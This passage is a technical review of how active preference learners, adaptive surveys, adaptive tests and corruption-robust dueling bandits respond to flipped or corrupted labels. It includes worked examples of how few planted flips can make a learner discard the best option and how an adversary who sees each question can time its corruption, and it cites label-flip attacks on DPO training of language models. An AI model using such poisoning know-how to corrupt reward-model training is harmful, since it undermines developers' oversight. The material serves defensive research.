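The learner labels a few random comparisons, then follows a near-tie rule, called margin sampling in work on classifiers, and asks about the comparison closest to its current threshold. Most of the random comparisons come from groups 1 and 4, so the threshold starts about halfway between them, in group 3. Every later question then comes from group 3, and its answer moves the threshold only within that group. The threshold settles in the middle of group 3, where it is wrong about all of group 2. Its error is 5%, twice the minimum, and even unlimited honest labels don't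 reduce it.

This failure needs an unlucky start. If the learner begins with 40 random comparisons, the chance that none comes from group 2 is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%. In another 27% of cases, exactly one comes from group 2, and someone who can flip one label can corrupt it. With that flip, the chance of starting without an honest label from group 2 rises from 13% to 40%. The near-tie rule does not return to the group, so no later answer contradicts the flipped label. A learner that picks at random would keep drawing 5% of its questions from group 2, and would get an average of two honest answers from it in the next 40.

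#### Learners that keep more than one threshold

The near-tie learner fails because it relies on a single best guess. Dasgupta's survey *Two faces of active learning* describes learners that keep every plausible threshold and ask about any comparison on which those thresholds disagree. In the four-group example, every threshold between groups 1 and 4 is plausible at first. These thresholds disagree about group 2, so such a learner asks about it.

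The simplest version, a relative of the halving search, discards every threshold that contradicts an answer, so one flipped "no" from group 2 permanently removes the best threshold. A more tolerant version keeps any threshold whose error on the labels so far is within some margin of the lowest error. One flip among 40 labels raises the best threshold's error by 2.5 percentage points and can lower a rival's by 2.5, so a margin well above 5 points will usually protect the best threshold.

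Dasgupta and Hsu's method groups similar comparisons into clusters and asks about random members of each cluster. One version picks a cluster with probability proportional to its size times an upper bound on the share of minority answers in it. Because that bound falls only as labels accumulate, a few consistent answers cannot stop the method from sampling a cluster again.

In the earlier example with three kinds of comparison, someone has flipped three labels on A to "no", and the near-tie rule never returns to A. But with the simple interval that Dasgupta and Hsu suggest, 1/n + √(p(1 − p)/n), the upper bound on A's minority share is still 0.33 after those three labels. The bounds for B and C can't exceed 1, so if the three clusters are the same size, the chance that the next question is about A is at least 0.33/2.33, or one in seven. The first honest "yes" then raises A's bound to 0.72,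 which makes further questions about A more likely.

This method can do worse than random choice even when every answer is honest. In Dasgupta and Hsu's example, half of the comparisons are in a cluster with 5% minority answers, which the learner could split into two pure parts. The other half are in a cluster that stays evenly mixed however finely the learner divides it. The method puts ten times as many questions into the mixed cluster as into the first, and those questions are wasted. In preference learning, the mixed cluster would be a set of true ties. Flipped labels can cause similar waste by making a pure cluster look mixed, but honest answers from that cluster gradually lower its bound again.

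### The winner's curse in adaptive surveys

Selection can also bias the estimates for comparisons that the learner does ask about. Companies use conjoint surveys, which ask people to compare products with different features, to estimate what each feature is worth to them. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, studied a widely used commercial version, Adaptive Conjoint Analysis. Respondents give the strength of their preference as a number, and the software follows a near-tie rule, picking the next pair so that the two products' estimated values are as close as possible.

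#### Two features and two questions

Suppose a product has two optional features, worth w₁ and w₂ to the respondent, with w₁ > w₂. The first question compares a product with only feature 1 to a product with only feature 2. The answer is w₁ − w₂ + e, where e is a random response error that averages zero. The second question asks for the value of whichever feature looks less valuable after that answer.

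- If e is above −(w₁ − w₂), feature 2 looks less valuable, so the survey measures w₂ directly. It estimates w₁ by adding the first answer, which puts the error e into that estimate. The most negative errors never lead to this question, so the errors that do lead to it average above zero, and the estimate of w₁ is too high on average.
- If e is below −(w₁ − w₂), feature 1 looks less valuable, so the survey measures w₁ directly. It estimates w₂ by subtracting the first answer, which puts −e into that estimate. Since e is negative, the estimate of w₂ is too high.

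With w₁ = 3, w₂ = 2 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, both estimates are 0.24 too high on average, which is 8% of w₁ and 12% of w₂. Hauser and Toubia prove that in this two-feature model the bias is always upward and proportionally larger for the less valuable feature.

A corrupted first answer misleads the learner in the same way. In the following runs, the respondent makes no random errors, but in two of them someone reverses the sign of the first answer.

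| Run | First answer | Second question and honest answer | Estimate of w₁ (true value 3) | Estimate of w₂ (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | +1 | feature 2, answer 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Flipped, with the clean run's questions | −1 | feature 2, answer 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Flipped, with the survey choosing | −1 | feature 1, answer 3 | 3 | 4 |

Both flipped runs rank the features in the wrong order. The flip directly lowers the estimate of w₁ by 2. The selection effect moves the error from w₁ to w₂ and changes it from an underestimate to an overestimate.

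The near-tie rule corrects this error if the survey allows repeated questions. In the last run, the smallest predicted gap is between the two features, so the rule selects that pair again. After k honest repeats, the least-squares estimate of w₂ is too high by 2/(k + 1), so nine repeats reduce the error from 2 to 0.2.

#### The simulations

Hauser and Toubia call the general effect a winner's curse, after the tendency of auction winners to overpay. The survey picks the question with the smallest predicted gap. Some gaps look small only because of estimation errors, so the actual answers tend to be larger than predicted, and the updates push the estimated values upward.

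In one simulation, 1,000 respondents each answered 20 questions about ten features worth 10, 20 and so on up to 100. The average estimate was 11.8 for the feature worth 10 and 111.6 for the feature worth 100. In further simulations, the average bias was 4.21 with the near-tie rule and 0.11 without it. The bias grew over roughly the first 20 questions and then levelled off.

In one test, Hauser and Toubia kept the questions the adaptive survey had chosen but drew new response errors for the answers. The questions were as close to ties as before, but they no longer depended on the errors in the data. The bias fell to 0.20, which was not statistically different from zero. So the near-tie questions alone did not cause the bias. It arose because the same errors influenced both the choice of questions and the estimates.

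The result may not fully apply to preference labels, which record only which option won. Hauser and Toubia also tested an adaptive survey that asks for choices instead of numbers, and they found no comparable bias. That survey used a different query rule, from a family of methods in which answer errors can spread in other ways.

### Why a correct model can ignore how the questions were chosen

A reply to Hauser and Toubia came from Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*. They argue that once the data are in, an analyst who uses the full likelihood can ignore how the survey selected its questions. The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the data for each possible value of the parameters w. For an adaptive survey it splits into two products:

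P(questions and answers | w) = ∏ P(answer t | question t, w) × ∏ P(question t | earlier questions and answers)

The learner picks each question using only the recorded data, so the second product doesn't contain w and cancels when Bayes' rule normalizes the posterior. The posterior is therefore the same as if someone had fixed the questions in advance.

This doesn't contradict the simulations. Hauser and Toubia average least-squares estimates over many surveys of people with the same true values and find that the average is too high. Liu, Otter and Allenby ask what one completed survey implies about w. Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020) summarize this debate in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* and explain that estimates from adaptive surveys can be biased in small samples and still converge on the true values as data accumulate.

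Danaf and colleagues extend the argument to surveys that ask respondents to choose between options. The estimates converge if the first questions don't depend on the respondent's tastes, the analyst fits the model to all the answers, and the likelihood matches the process that generated the data.

An unmodelled corrupted label breaks the last condition. The selection term still cancels, because the learner picks its questions from the recorded answers whether they are right or wrong. But P(answer | question, w) is wrong for the corrupted label, so the posterior is based on a false model. That is why, in the ticket example, the learner with no error allowance ruled out the true value and the one with an allowance of 0.1 recovered, although both chose their own questions. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) makes the same point about a 1992 version of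 this defence, which also assumes a well-specified model.

Deleting the first few answers because they seem suspect can introduce a new error. Danaf and colleagues, who study models that estimate how tastes vary across many people, warn that leaving out data makes the estimates inconsistent. The early answers determined which questions each person saw later, so the people who saw a given question are not a random sample, and the model can't allow for this without the early answers. Deletion doesn't cause this problem if the early answers had nothing to do with the person's tastes, as with random clicking, but flipped answers still depend on those tastes. Refitting all the data with an allowance for errors avoids the problem.

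A similar bias appears when one model is fitted to people with different preferences, even if nobody makes response errors. Suppose the two features are worth different amounts to different people. After the first question, the survey asks each person to value the feature they care about less, so the second answers underrepresent people who value a feature highly. When Hauser and Toubia simulated ten features and fitted one set of values to everyone's answers, the estimates were 41% lower than with non-adaptive questions.

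### When no setting of the model is right

Under misspecification, even the best setting of the parameters is wrong somewhere, and the choice of questions determines where the learner makes its errors. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the resulting error into three parts. Let f* be the true function, f̄ the best available model and f̂ the model that the learner fits. Averaged over the situations in which developers will use the model,

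error of f̂ = average of (f̄ − f*)² + average of (f̂ − f̄)² + 2 × average of (f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)

The first term is misspecification bias, which no amount of data can change. The second is estimation error, the distance between the fitted model and the best one. The third depends on whether the two errors have the same sign. Suppose the best model's prediction for some comparison is 0.1 too high. If the fitted model's prediction is another 0.1 higher, the squared error is 0.04, of which 0.02 comes from the third term. If it is 0.1 lower than the best model's, the errors cancel and the squared error is zero. Tang and colleagues call these cases error amplification and de-amplification.

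#### The density ratio

They also prove an upper bound on the error, which has the form

error ≤ C × (B² + sampling term + interaction term)

B is the largest gap between the best available model and the truth. The sampling term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of labels. The interaction term reflects how the misspecification and estimation errors combine on the training questions. C, the density ratio, is the largest ratio of a comparison's share in later use to its share in training.

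C multiplies everything in the brackets, including B², which does not shrink as labels are added. Suppose B = 0.1. If the training questions match later use, C = 1 and the misspecification term is 0.01. If some kind of comparison is ten times rarer in training than in use, C = 10 and the term is 0.1, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.32 instead of 0.1.

The four-group example shows how this ratio can grow as the learner collects labels. Of 40 random starting comparisons, two come from group 2 on average. If the near-tie rule never selects another comparison from that group, the group's share of the training set falls to 0.5% after 400 labels and 0.05% after 4,000. Its share in use stays at 5%, so the ratio rises from 10 to 100.

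Tang and colleagues assume that every comparison has some chance of appearing in training. If that chance is zero for a comparison that occurs in use, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. This can happen when the model wrongly treats a comparison as settled, because a near-tie rule then never selects it.

However, the theorem concerns model error, not corrupted labels, so it applies to a corrupted start only by analogy. It assumes that the same question produces the same distribution of answers in training and in use, and a flipped label violates that assumption. In both cases, though, the model is wrong in some way, and the choice of questions affects how much harm this does.

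#### Representative questions are not enough

Tang and colleagues tested several query rules on misspecified models. In the simplest test, they fitted a straight line to a curve. The standard rule, which maximises expected information gain, had a higher error than a rule that also rewards questions similar to those the model will later be used on. A third rule, which also favours questions expected to produce de-amplification, had the lowest error.

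This third rule also did best in tests on locating sources of sound and choosing when to take blood samples after a drug dose. In both tests, its questions were the least representative of later use. The density ratio alone therefore doesn't determine the error, and Tang and colleagues leave open how close their bound is to the actual error. Misspecification and selection also interact in the simulated choices between gambles that Sloman and colleagues studied.

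### Reweighting the labels

If a learner asks about some comparisons too often and others too rarely, it can compensate by weighting the labels. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, study a learner that sees comparisons one at a time. For each one, it sets a probability p, asks for the label with that probability, and gives any label it receives a weight of 1/p. If p = 0.1, for example, the learner gets the label one time in ten and counts it ten times, so on average each comparison contributes as much as it would if the learner had asked for every label.

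The weighted learner provably converges on the best available model if p, the probability of requesting a label, never falls below some positive minimum. But with a minimum of 0.1, it could need up to 200 times as many examples as a learner that labels everything, under the proven bound.

Their more practical rule has no fixed minimum. It keeps a set of candidate models, sets p to roughly the spread of their predictions, and discards a candidate only when its weighted error exceeds the lowest error by more than an allowed slack. With 1,000 candidates and a 5% failure probability, the slack exceeds 1 for about the first 220 comparisons. Errors can't exceed 1, so during this phase the learner discards nothing and asks about every comparison on which any two candidates differ. Flipped labels therefore can't influence which comparisons it asks about. But a loop with a budget of 60 questions,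 like Zhou and Biyik's, would never get past this phase and would save few labels.

#### Weights for a fixed pool

Farquhar and colleagues derive weights for the more common case in which the learner picks from a fixed pool without repeating a question. If the pool has N comparisons, the learner will label M of them, and it chose its m-th question with probability q, the weight is

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

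A question chosen with the same probability as under random selection gets a weight of 1. With N = 1,000, M = 60 and m = 10, a question five times as likely to be chosen as under random selection gets a weight of 0.24, and one a fifth as likely gets a weight of 4.8.

The method requires every remaining comparison to have a nonzero chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues show that if the learner never selects some comparisons, the weighted estimate of its error leaves out exactly their contribution. In the four-group example, the near-tie learner's threshold is wrong only about group 2. If the learner never selects comparisons from group 2, the weighted estimate of error is 0% for that threshold and 2.5% for the best one, so the learner would still choose the wrong threshold.

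Farquhar and colleagues suggest giving every comparison a chance of being picked, either by turning the query rule's scores into probabilities or by picking at random in a small share of rounds. If the near-tie learner picks one question in ten at random, 0.5% of its questions are about group 2, so it has only a 26% chance of asking about that group at least once in 60 questions. Weighting can guarantee the right answer in the long run but may not produce it within a typical labelling budget.

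#### Weights and wrong labels

Weights correct for how often the learner asks about each comparison, but they don't correct wrong answers. If someone flips the labels on one kind of comparison, the weighted error converges to the error measured against the flipped labels. A weight can also magnify a single wrong label. In the example with one random question in ten, a label from group 2 gets a weight of about 10, so a flipped label there counts about ten times as much as in an unweighted fit.

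A weighted learner can recover from a few early label flips if every comparison keeps a fixed minimum probability of being selected. The learner then continues to receive honest labels for the corrupted comparison, so the influence of one early flip shrinks as the total number of labels grows. The learner cannot recover if flips continue at the same rate.

Farquhar and colleagues found that weighting labels to correct for sampling bias improved linear regression, where every label influences the whole fit. In a neural network of about 80,000 parameters that classifies images of handwritten digits, the weights removed the sampling bias but made the trained model slightly worse. Active learning favours difficult examples, which makes the measured error too high, while overfitting makes it too low. In their experiments, the two effects partly cancelled until the weights removed the first. Reward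 models for language models are also large neural networks, so weighting may not improve them.

### Near-tie questions in high dimensions

Near-tie sampling can also do worse than random sampling when there are many more features than labels, even if the learner knows where the ties are. Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang prove this in *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (2023) for logistic regression, the type of model behind the Bradley–Terry formula. In their setting, a single feature determines the label and no label is wrong.

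A poor first model, trained on a small starting sample, is not the only reason adaptive sampling can pick poor questions. Țifrea and colleagues also analyse a learner that measures the distance to the true boundary instead of its own estimate. It still does worse than random sampling if the random starting sample makes up only a small share of all labels.

Adaptive sampling can mislead even with honest answers because examples near the boundary contain little of the feature that matters. For a rough calculation, suppose there are 100 labels and 1,000 features, 999 of which are noise with a standard deviation of 1. A simple classifier adds up all the labelled examples, after reversing the sign of those labelled "no". The noise in the sum has a length of about √(100 × 999) = 316. If each labelled example has a value of 3 on the feature that matters, the sum on that feature is 300, and the classifier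 is wrong about only 0.2% of new examples that also have a value of 3. If the learner instead picks examples near the boundary with a value of 0.3, the sum is 30, and the error on new examples with a value of 3 rises to 39%.

In experiments on data sets from fields such as finance, chemistry and medical imaging, Țifrea and colleagues also found that near-tie sampling does worse than random sampling when the label budget is small. With many labels it does better, as the theory for few features predicts. A larger random starting sample narrows the gap at small budgets.

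Without clean runs of both learners, a researcher can blame early flipped labels for an active learner's higher error when the near-tie rule alone caused it. In that case, replacing the flipped labels with honest ones wouldn't help, but a larger random starting sample might.

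## Guarantees for learners facing a fixed number of corrupted answers

Research on bandit problems includes proofs of how much harm an adversary can do by corrupting a limited number of the answers given to a learner that chooses its own questions. Most work on sampling bias doesn't cover this case.

### Bandits, duels and the corruption budget

In a bandit problem, a learner picks one of K options in each of T rounds and sees a random reward for that option only. Its regret is the total average reward it gives up by not always picking the best option. If the best option earns 0.8 on average and another earns 0.6, each pick of the weaker option adds 0.2 to the regret. Regret stops growing once the learner always picks the best option, so a bound on regret limits how long wrong answers can mislead it.

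In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options in each round and sees only which one wins. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026) describe two meanings of "best" in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*. A Condorcet winner beats every other option head to head, but there may be none if preferences form a cycle. A Borda winner has the highest chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent, and one always exists.

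*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced the corruption budget C, with click fraud and fake reviews as examples of corruption. C limits the total amount by which an adversary can change the rewards the learner sees, summed over all rounds. With binary answers, C is the largest number of labels the adversary can flip. The guarantees hold no matter when the adversary chooses to flip them.

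### How a few early flips remove the best option

Active arm elimination, a standard bandit algorithm, samples the options ("arms") in turn. After n samples of each, it draws an interval around each option's average reward, with a half-width of about √(L/n), where L grows with the logarithm of T. When one option's interval lies entirely below another's, the algorithm permanently discards the lower option.

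Suppose people say "yes" to option A 80% of the time and to option B 60% of the time. With 10,000 rounds and a 5% failure probability, L is 13.6 in the version that Lykouris and colleagues analyse. If every answer is honest, the learner discards B after about 1,360 samples of each option, with a regret of about 270.

If someone flips every "yes" to A from the start, A's average is 0 and B's is about 0.6, so the learner discards A after about 150 samples of each. That takes about 120 flips, or 1.2% of the rounds. The learner picks B in all of the remaining 9,700 rounds, and its regret reaches about 1,970. Later uncorrupted answers can't correct the mistake, because none of them is about A.

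The number of flips needed grows only with log T. With a million rounds, about 160 flips are enough, and the regret is about 200,000. A single flip permanently removed the true value in the halving search, which had no error allowance. An elimination learner withstands a single flip because its intervals allow for chance errors, but they don't allow for a run of planted answers.

Lykouris and colleagues prove that any algorithm with low enough regret on clean data must have this weakness. If its regret grows only as log(T)/Δ, where Δ is the gap between two options, it can sample the worse option only about log(T)/Δ² times, so it must go through a long stretch of rounds in which it samples that option only a handful of times. An adversary can corrupt the rounds before this stretch so that the best option looks like the worse one, and the learner then rarely samples the best option during the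 stretch. For some corruption budgets C, the regret is at least proportional to C with constant probability.

### Wider intervals and slower copies

If the learner knows C, the number of corrupted answers, it can widen its confidence intervals to account for them. Flipping C answers can shift an average of n answers by at most C/n, so Lykouris and colleagues add C/n to each half-width. The best option then almost certainly remains a candidate, and the learner keeps collecting uncorrupted answers about it.

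In the example, a learner prepared for 120 flips keeps A and discards B after about 4,200 samples of each. Its regret is about 840, which is three times that of the clean run but less than half that of the unprotected learner. However, when nobody flips any labels, the wider intervals raise the learner's regret from 270 to about 670, because it needs about 3,340 samples of each option.

Lykouris and colleagues avoid most of this penalty by running two copies of the elimination algorithm. In each round, the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. The slow copy therefore receives one corrupted answer on average and at most six with 95% probability.

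The fast copy also discards any option that the slow copy discards. Suppose early flips have made the fast copy discard A. The slow copy keeps sampling A and eventually discards B, which leaves the fast copy with no options. The learner then picks A, which the slow copy still has.

With C = 120, the slow copy gets about 83 of the 10,000 rounds, but it needs more than 1,360 samples of each option to recover. At that rate, recovery takes at least 330,000 rounds.

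If the learner doesn't know the number of corrupted answers C, it can run about log T copies of its algorithm and use copy ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ. Copies with 2^ℓ ≥ C receive so few corrupted answers that they behave almost as if the data were clean. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret bound is the usual regret of learning from clean data plus a term proportional to K·C/Δ.

The protection works only if the adversary doesn't know which copy the learner is using. Lykouris and colleagues assume that the adversary fixes each round's corruption before the learner draws its option, but a bribed judge sees the question before answering. Once the fast copy has dropped A, any question about A must come from the slow copy, so the judge can save all the flips for those questions.

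Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, study this stronger kind of adversary for ordinary bandits, where the learner sees numerical rewards. Many algorithms weight each answer by 1/p, as Beygelzimer and colleagues do. An adversary who sees the question can wait to corrupt an answer until the learner tries a rarely sampled option. If p = 0.01 for that option, one unit of corruption shifts its reward estimate by 100 units. Di and Gu's algorithm replaces the 1/p weighting with a limit on how much a single answer can change each option's estimate.

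### Never discarding an option for good

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) changes the elimination rule. Its algorithm works in epochs whose minimum length roughly quadruples each time. It samples each option in proportion to 1/gap², so options that look bad get fewer samples but never zero. It estimates the gaps from the previous epoch's answers alone, so the effect of early corruption gradually fades.

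In the proof, a corruption of size c in an epoch of N rounds adds 2c/N to the possible error in the estimated gaps, and this contribution shrinks by a factor of eight with each later epoch. For example, 100 flips in an epoch of 1,000 rounds contribute 0.2 at first, 0.025 one epoch later and 0.003 after two. The minimum epoch length grows by a factor of four each time, so the regret caused by the flips roughly halves from one epoch to the next, and its total stays proportional to the number of flips.

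With K options and C corrupted answers, the regret is at most on the order of K·C, plus roughly the usual regret of learning from clean data. In the earlier result, C was also divided by the gap Δ. The algorithm doesn't need to know C, but it learns too slowly for small query budgets. With two options, 10,000 rounds and a 5% failure probability, the constants in the proof make the first epoch about 17,000 rounds long, which is longer than the whole run.

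### Giving less weight to answers about uncertain comparisons

The methods above treat the options as unrelated. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies a problem closer to training a reward model. In each round, the learner sees a context, such as a user's prompt, and picks two responses. A response's reward is a weighted sum of d features. The adversary sees the chosen pair and the honest answer before deciding whether to flip that answer.

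When the algorithm fits its model, it gives each answer the weight

min(1, α/u)

where u is the model's uncertainty about the comparison at the time and α is a threshold. The uncertainty is large when the two responses differ in ways that earlier comparisons have not tested. Without the weights, a flip could move the fit by an amount proportional to u. With them, it can move the fit by at most α, so C flips can move it by at most αC. Di and colleagues set α to √d/(C√κ), which makes this total √(d/κ) for any C, about as large as the error from random answers. Here κ is the slope of the curve that converts reward gaps into win probabilities, measured where the curve is flattest.

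The learner picks the pair with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus a bonus proportional to the uncertainty u. It never discards an option, and its uncertainty about a neglected comparison stays high, so the bonus can lead it to query that comparison again. But the bonus also favours the comparisons whose answers get the least weight.

At the start every comparison is uncertain, so early answers get the least weight. With four features, C = 20 and κ = 0.105 (the value for a Bradley–Terry model whose weight vector has length at most 1), α is 0.31. If two responses are one unit apart in their features, the first answer about them then counts as 0.31 of an answer. If the learner kept asking about the same pair, new answers would count in full only after about 140 repeats. The weights limit the damage from early flips, but they also slow learning from early uncorrupted answers.

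### Regret bounds for dueling bandits

Di and colleagues prove that the regret is at most on the order of (d√T + dC)/κ, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can guarantee a better rate across all such problems. The corruption term, dC/κ, does not grow with T, so it adds less to the average regret per round as the run gets longer. The two terms are equal when C = √T, which is 100 flips in 10,000 rounds (1%) or 1,000 flips in a million (0.1%).

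The factor d arises because the adversary sees each question. Suppose only one of d unrelated options is good. The adversary then needs to flip answers only when the learner tries that option. To outlast C flips, the learner has to try the good option more than C times, and since it doesn't know which one is good, it has to try all of them that often. With ten options and 20 flips, that takes about 200 rounds.

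The table compares this result with other bounds for dueling bandits. Δ is the margin by which the best option beats another one, and the sum covers all options except the best. D is the loss caused by delayed answers.

| Source | Setting | Regret, ignoring constants and logarithms | Does the learner need C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) | K unrelated options, one of which beats all others | C + sum of 1/Δ + √K | No |
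| Di and colleagues | d shared features, adversary sees the pair | (d√T + dC)/κ | An upper limit |
| Oh (2026), in *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* | d shared features, delayed answers | d(√T + C + D) | Yes, to set the weights |
| Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* | K options, preferences may change arbitrarily | K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | There is no budget |

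Di and colleagues list an earlier algorithm for K unrelated options. Its bound multiplies C by K² and divides it by the smallest gap, which gives 1,000·C for ten options and a smallest gap of 0.1. The bound in *Versatile Dueling Bandits* has no such multiplier on C, and the average regret per round falls to zero as long as C grows more slowly than T.

Delays matter for preference learning because many loops send comparisons to judges in batches. Oh argues that delays make each corrupted answer more influential, since the learner has fewer answers at any given time. In the proven bound, however, the effects of delay and corruption are only added together. D, which measures delay in the bound, is the average delay if delays are random and the square root of the total delay if an adversary chooses them.

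In *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries*, Cao, Shi and Shroff (2026) consider users who state their priorities directly, for example by asking for a cheap and clean hotel. They prove a limit on what any method can learn when some of these statements are corrupted. Their own method performs close to the best possible when the corruption is sparse.

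#### When the learner doesn't know C

Di and colleagues' algorithm needs an upper limit on C in advance. If the actual number of flips stays within the limit, the regret grows with the limit, not the actual number. If the flips exceed the limit, the guarantee no longer holds, and the regret can grow in proportion to T.

A developer can set the limit to √T without increasing the order of the regret, because d times the limit is then no larger than d√T. Setting it much higher involves a trade-off for any algorithm, because one that is nearly optimal on clean data can't keep its average regret per round falling towards zero once C reaches the order of √T. Di and colleagues cite a proof of this, which applies to adversaries who see the question. The algorithms of Lykouris and colleagues and of Gupta and colleagues don't need to know C, but they assume that the adversary acts before the learner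 draws its option.

#### Guarantees with no budget

Saha and colleagues let preferences change arbitrarily in every round. Their guarantee depends on K^(1/3)·T^(2/3), which is 1,000 for ten options (K) and 10,000 rounds (T). It holds for any number of planted answers, but it compares the learner with the option that does best when the planted answers are counted.

Gupta and colleagues object to measuring regret this way in cases such as click fraud, where the goal is to do well on genuine clicks. The same objection applies to corrupted preference labels, because a learner can have low regret by this measure and still be far from what honest judges want.

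### Early and late corruption

A flip in the first round uses as much of the budget C as a flip halfway through, but a few results depend on the timing. One older type of guarantee requires that corruption never shrink the apparent gap between options by more than a constant factor. Gupta and colleagues point out that this condition excludes almost any early corruption, because a few flips can reverse a gap estimated from a few answers.

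The paper also analyses the case where all the corruption falls in the first C rounds and the learner doesn't know C. The learner restarts the elimination algorithm at rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, ignoring all earlier answers each time. If the corruption ends at round 60, the run that starts at round 64 uses only uncorrupted answers. The regret is on the order of C plus the usual regret on clean data, without the factor K in the paper's general bound.

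Restarting also avoids the problem that Danaf and colleagues found with deleting early survey answers, because a restarted learner chooses its questions using only new answers. However, restarting discards honest answers too, so the new run starts with very little information.

Corruption later in a run can be worse than early corruption. Gupta and colleagues construct an example for their own algorithm in which the best option earns 1 and the others earn 0, but the adversary makes the best option earn 0 for one whole epoch in the middle of the run. The learner then loses everything it has learned and samples all K options equally in the next epoch, which is K times as long. The regret from that epoch alone is about (K − 1)·C.

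*Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) gives another reason why the timing of wrong feedback can matter. For a dueling bandit whose options are points in a continuous space, it splits the regret bound into one part from choosing under uncertainty and another from wrong feedback. The second part sums, over all rounds, the feedback error multiplied by the distance between the learner's choice and a point very close to the best option. An error of a given size can therefore add more to the bound while the learner is still far from the best option, as it usually is early on.

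No learner can entirely avoid losses from early corruption. Gupta and colleagues take two options that earn 0 and 1 and let an adversary swap their rewards at random in half of the first 2C rounds. The learner can't tell the options apart during those rounds, so it picks the worse one about half the time and loses about C in reward.

### What regret does not measure

The bounds apply to long runs, but preference learners often have small budgets, such as Zhou and Biyik's 60 questions. In Di and colleagues' setting, if the weight vector has a length of at most 1, each round adds at most 4 to the regret, so the total after T rounds can't exceed 4T. With d = 20 features and κ = 0.105, the bound's d√T/κ term falls below 4T only after about 2,300 rounds, even if all constants are 1 and no answers are flipped. Before that, the bound is weaker than the 4T limit. Learners may still recover within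 60 questions, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

Minimizing regret is also a different goal from learning a preference model. In Di and colleagues' definition, a round adds no regret only if both options are as good as the best one, so a perfect learner could compare the best option with itself forever and learn nothing from the answers. A preference learner, by contrast, can benefit from asking about two poor options if the answer improves its model.

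A learner can therefore have low regret and still have wrong estimates for options it has stopped choosing. Suppose early flipped labels reverse the order of two poor chatbot responses. Once a bandit algorithm has found a better response, correcting that order does little to reduce its regret. But the error matters if developers later train a policy on the reward model and the policy starts to produce responses like those two.

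The theorems also mostly assume that the learner's choice doesn't affect what it can choose next. Tsuchiya and colleagues drop that assumption for dueling bandits, using the example of a recommendation system where the pair shown to a user changes the user's next situation. The best possible regret then rises by a factor of H^(1/3), where H is the number of steps in each episode, so eight steps double the regret. Their model has no corruption budget, so the result doesn't show how much more harm a few flipped answers do when they also change the later options.

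Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, come closer to measuring the accuracy of the model. They bound how far up to a given number of flipped labels can move the parameters of a language model trained directly on preferences. Before training, their method removes the comparisons whose labels would have the largest effect if flipped, without trying to identify which ones were flipped.

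Removing comparisons also distorts the fit, even when no labels are corrupted. The resulting error in the training gradient is at most 4β·k/N, where k is the number of comparisons removed, N is the size of the data set and β is a training constant. With 1,000 comparisons and 20 removed, the bound is 0.08β. It assumes a fixed data set, so it covers only the direct effect of flipped labels.

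## Wrong answers placed first in adaptive tests and preference surveys

Proofs about corruption budgets need long runs, but many preference learners stop after 60 questions or fewer. Adaptive tests are about that short, and researchers who simulate test takers can place wrong answers at the start. A computerized adaptive test re-estimates a person's ability after each answer, then gives the question, or item, that is most informative at that estimate. According to *The impacts of computer adaptive testing from a variety of perspectives*, most such tests choose items that the person has a 50% chance of answering correctly. This works much like a near-tie rule.

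Adaptive tests also use a model similar to the one in preference learning. In the simplest version, the chance of a right answer depends on the person's ability minus the item's difficulty, through the same curve that the Bradley-Terry model applies to the difference between two options' scores. A wrong answer from someone who knows the material corresponds to a corrupted label.

### Tests that begin with forced mistakes

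Candell (1988), in *Application of Appropriateness Measurement to a Problem in Adaptive Testing*, simulated adaptive tests of 15, 20 and 25 items in which the first one to five answers were random. Two random answers were enough to cause a significant underestimate of ability. Random answers are a milder corruption than flipped ones, because some are right by luck.

In *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, Rulison and Loken (2009) forced simulated examinees to get the first two answers both wrong or both right. The test still considerably underestimated able examinees 45 items after they started with two mistakes. The bias was much smaller for weak examinees who started with two lucky guesses. Rulison and Loken also note that an estimate that drops early and then climbs until the test ends can reveal a bad start, in which case the true ability may be higher than the final estimate.

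In *The Effect of Aberrant Responses on Ability Estimation in Computer Adaptive Tests*, Gören, Kara and colleagues (2022) simulated 2,600 examinees, 200 at each of 13 ability levels from −3 to +3. They forced zero, one or two wrong answers on medium-difficulty items at the start, then let examinees answer the rest according to their true ability. In 30-item tests scored with the three-parameter model, which allows for lucky guesses, the root mean square error of the ability estimate was 0.358 with no forced errors, 0.419 with one and 0.435 with two.

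These averages probably hide larger drops for some examinees. A forced mistake has little effect on the estimate for an examinee at −3, who would probably have missed a medium item anyway, but an examinee at +3 would almost never have missed it. With one forced error, the average estimate was 0.11 too low. If every estimate had dropped by 0.11, the root mean square error would have risen only to about 0.37, but it rose to 0.419.

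### Why an early miss costs more than a lucky guess

In the three-parameter model, the chance that a person of ability θ answers an item correctly is

P(right) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

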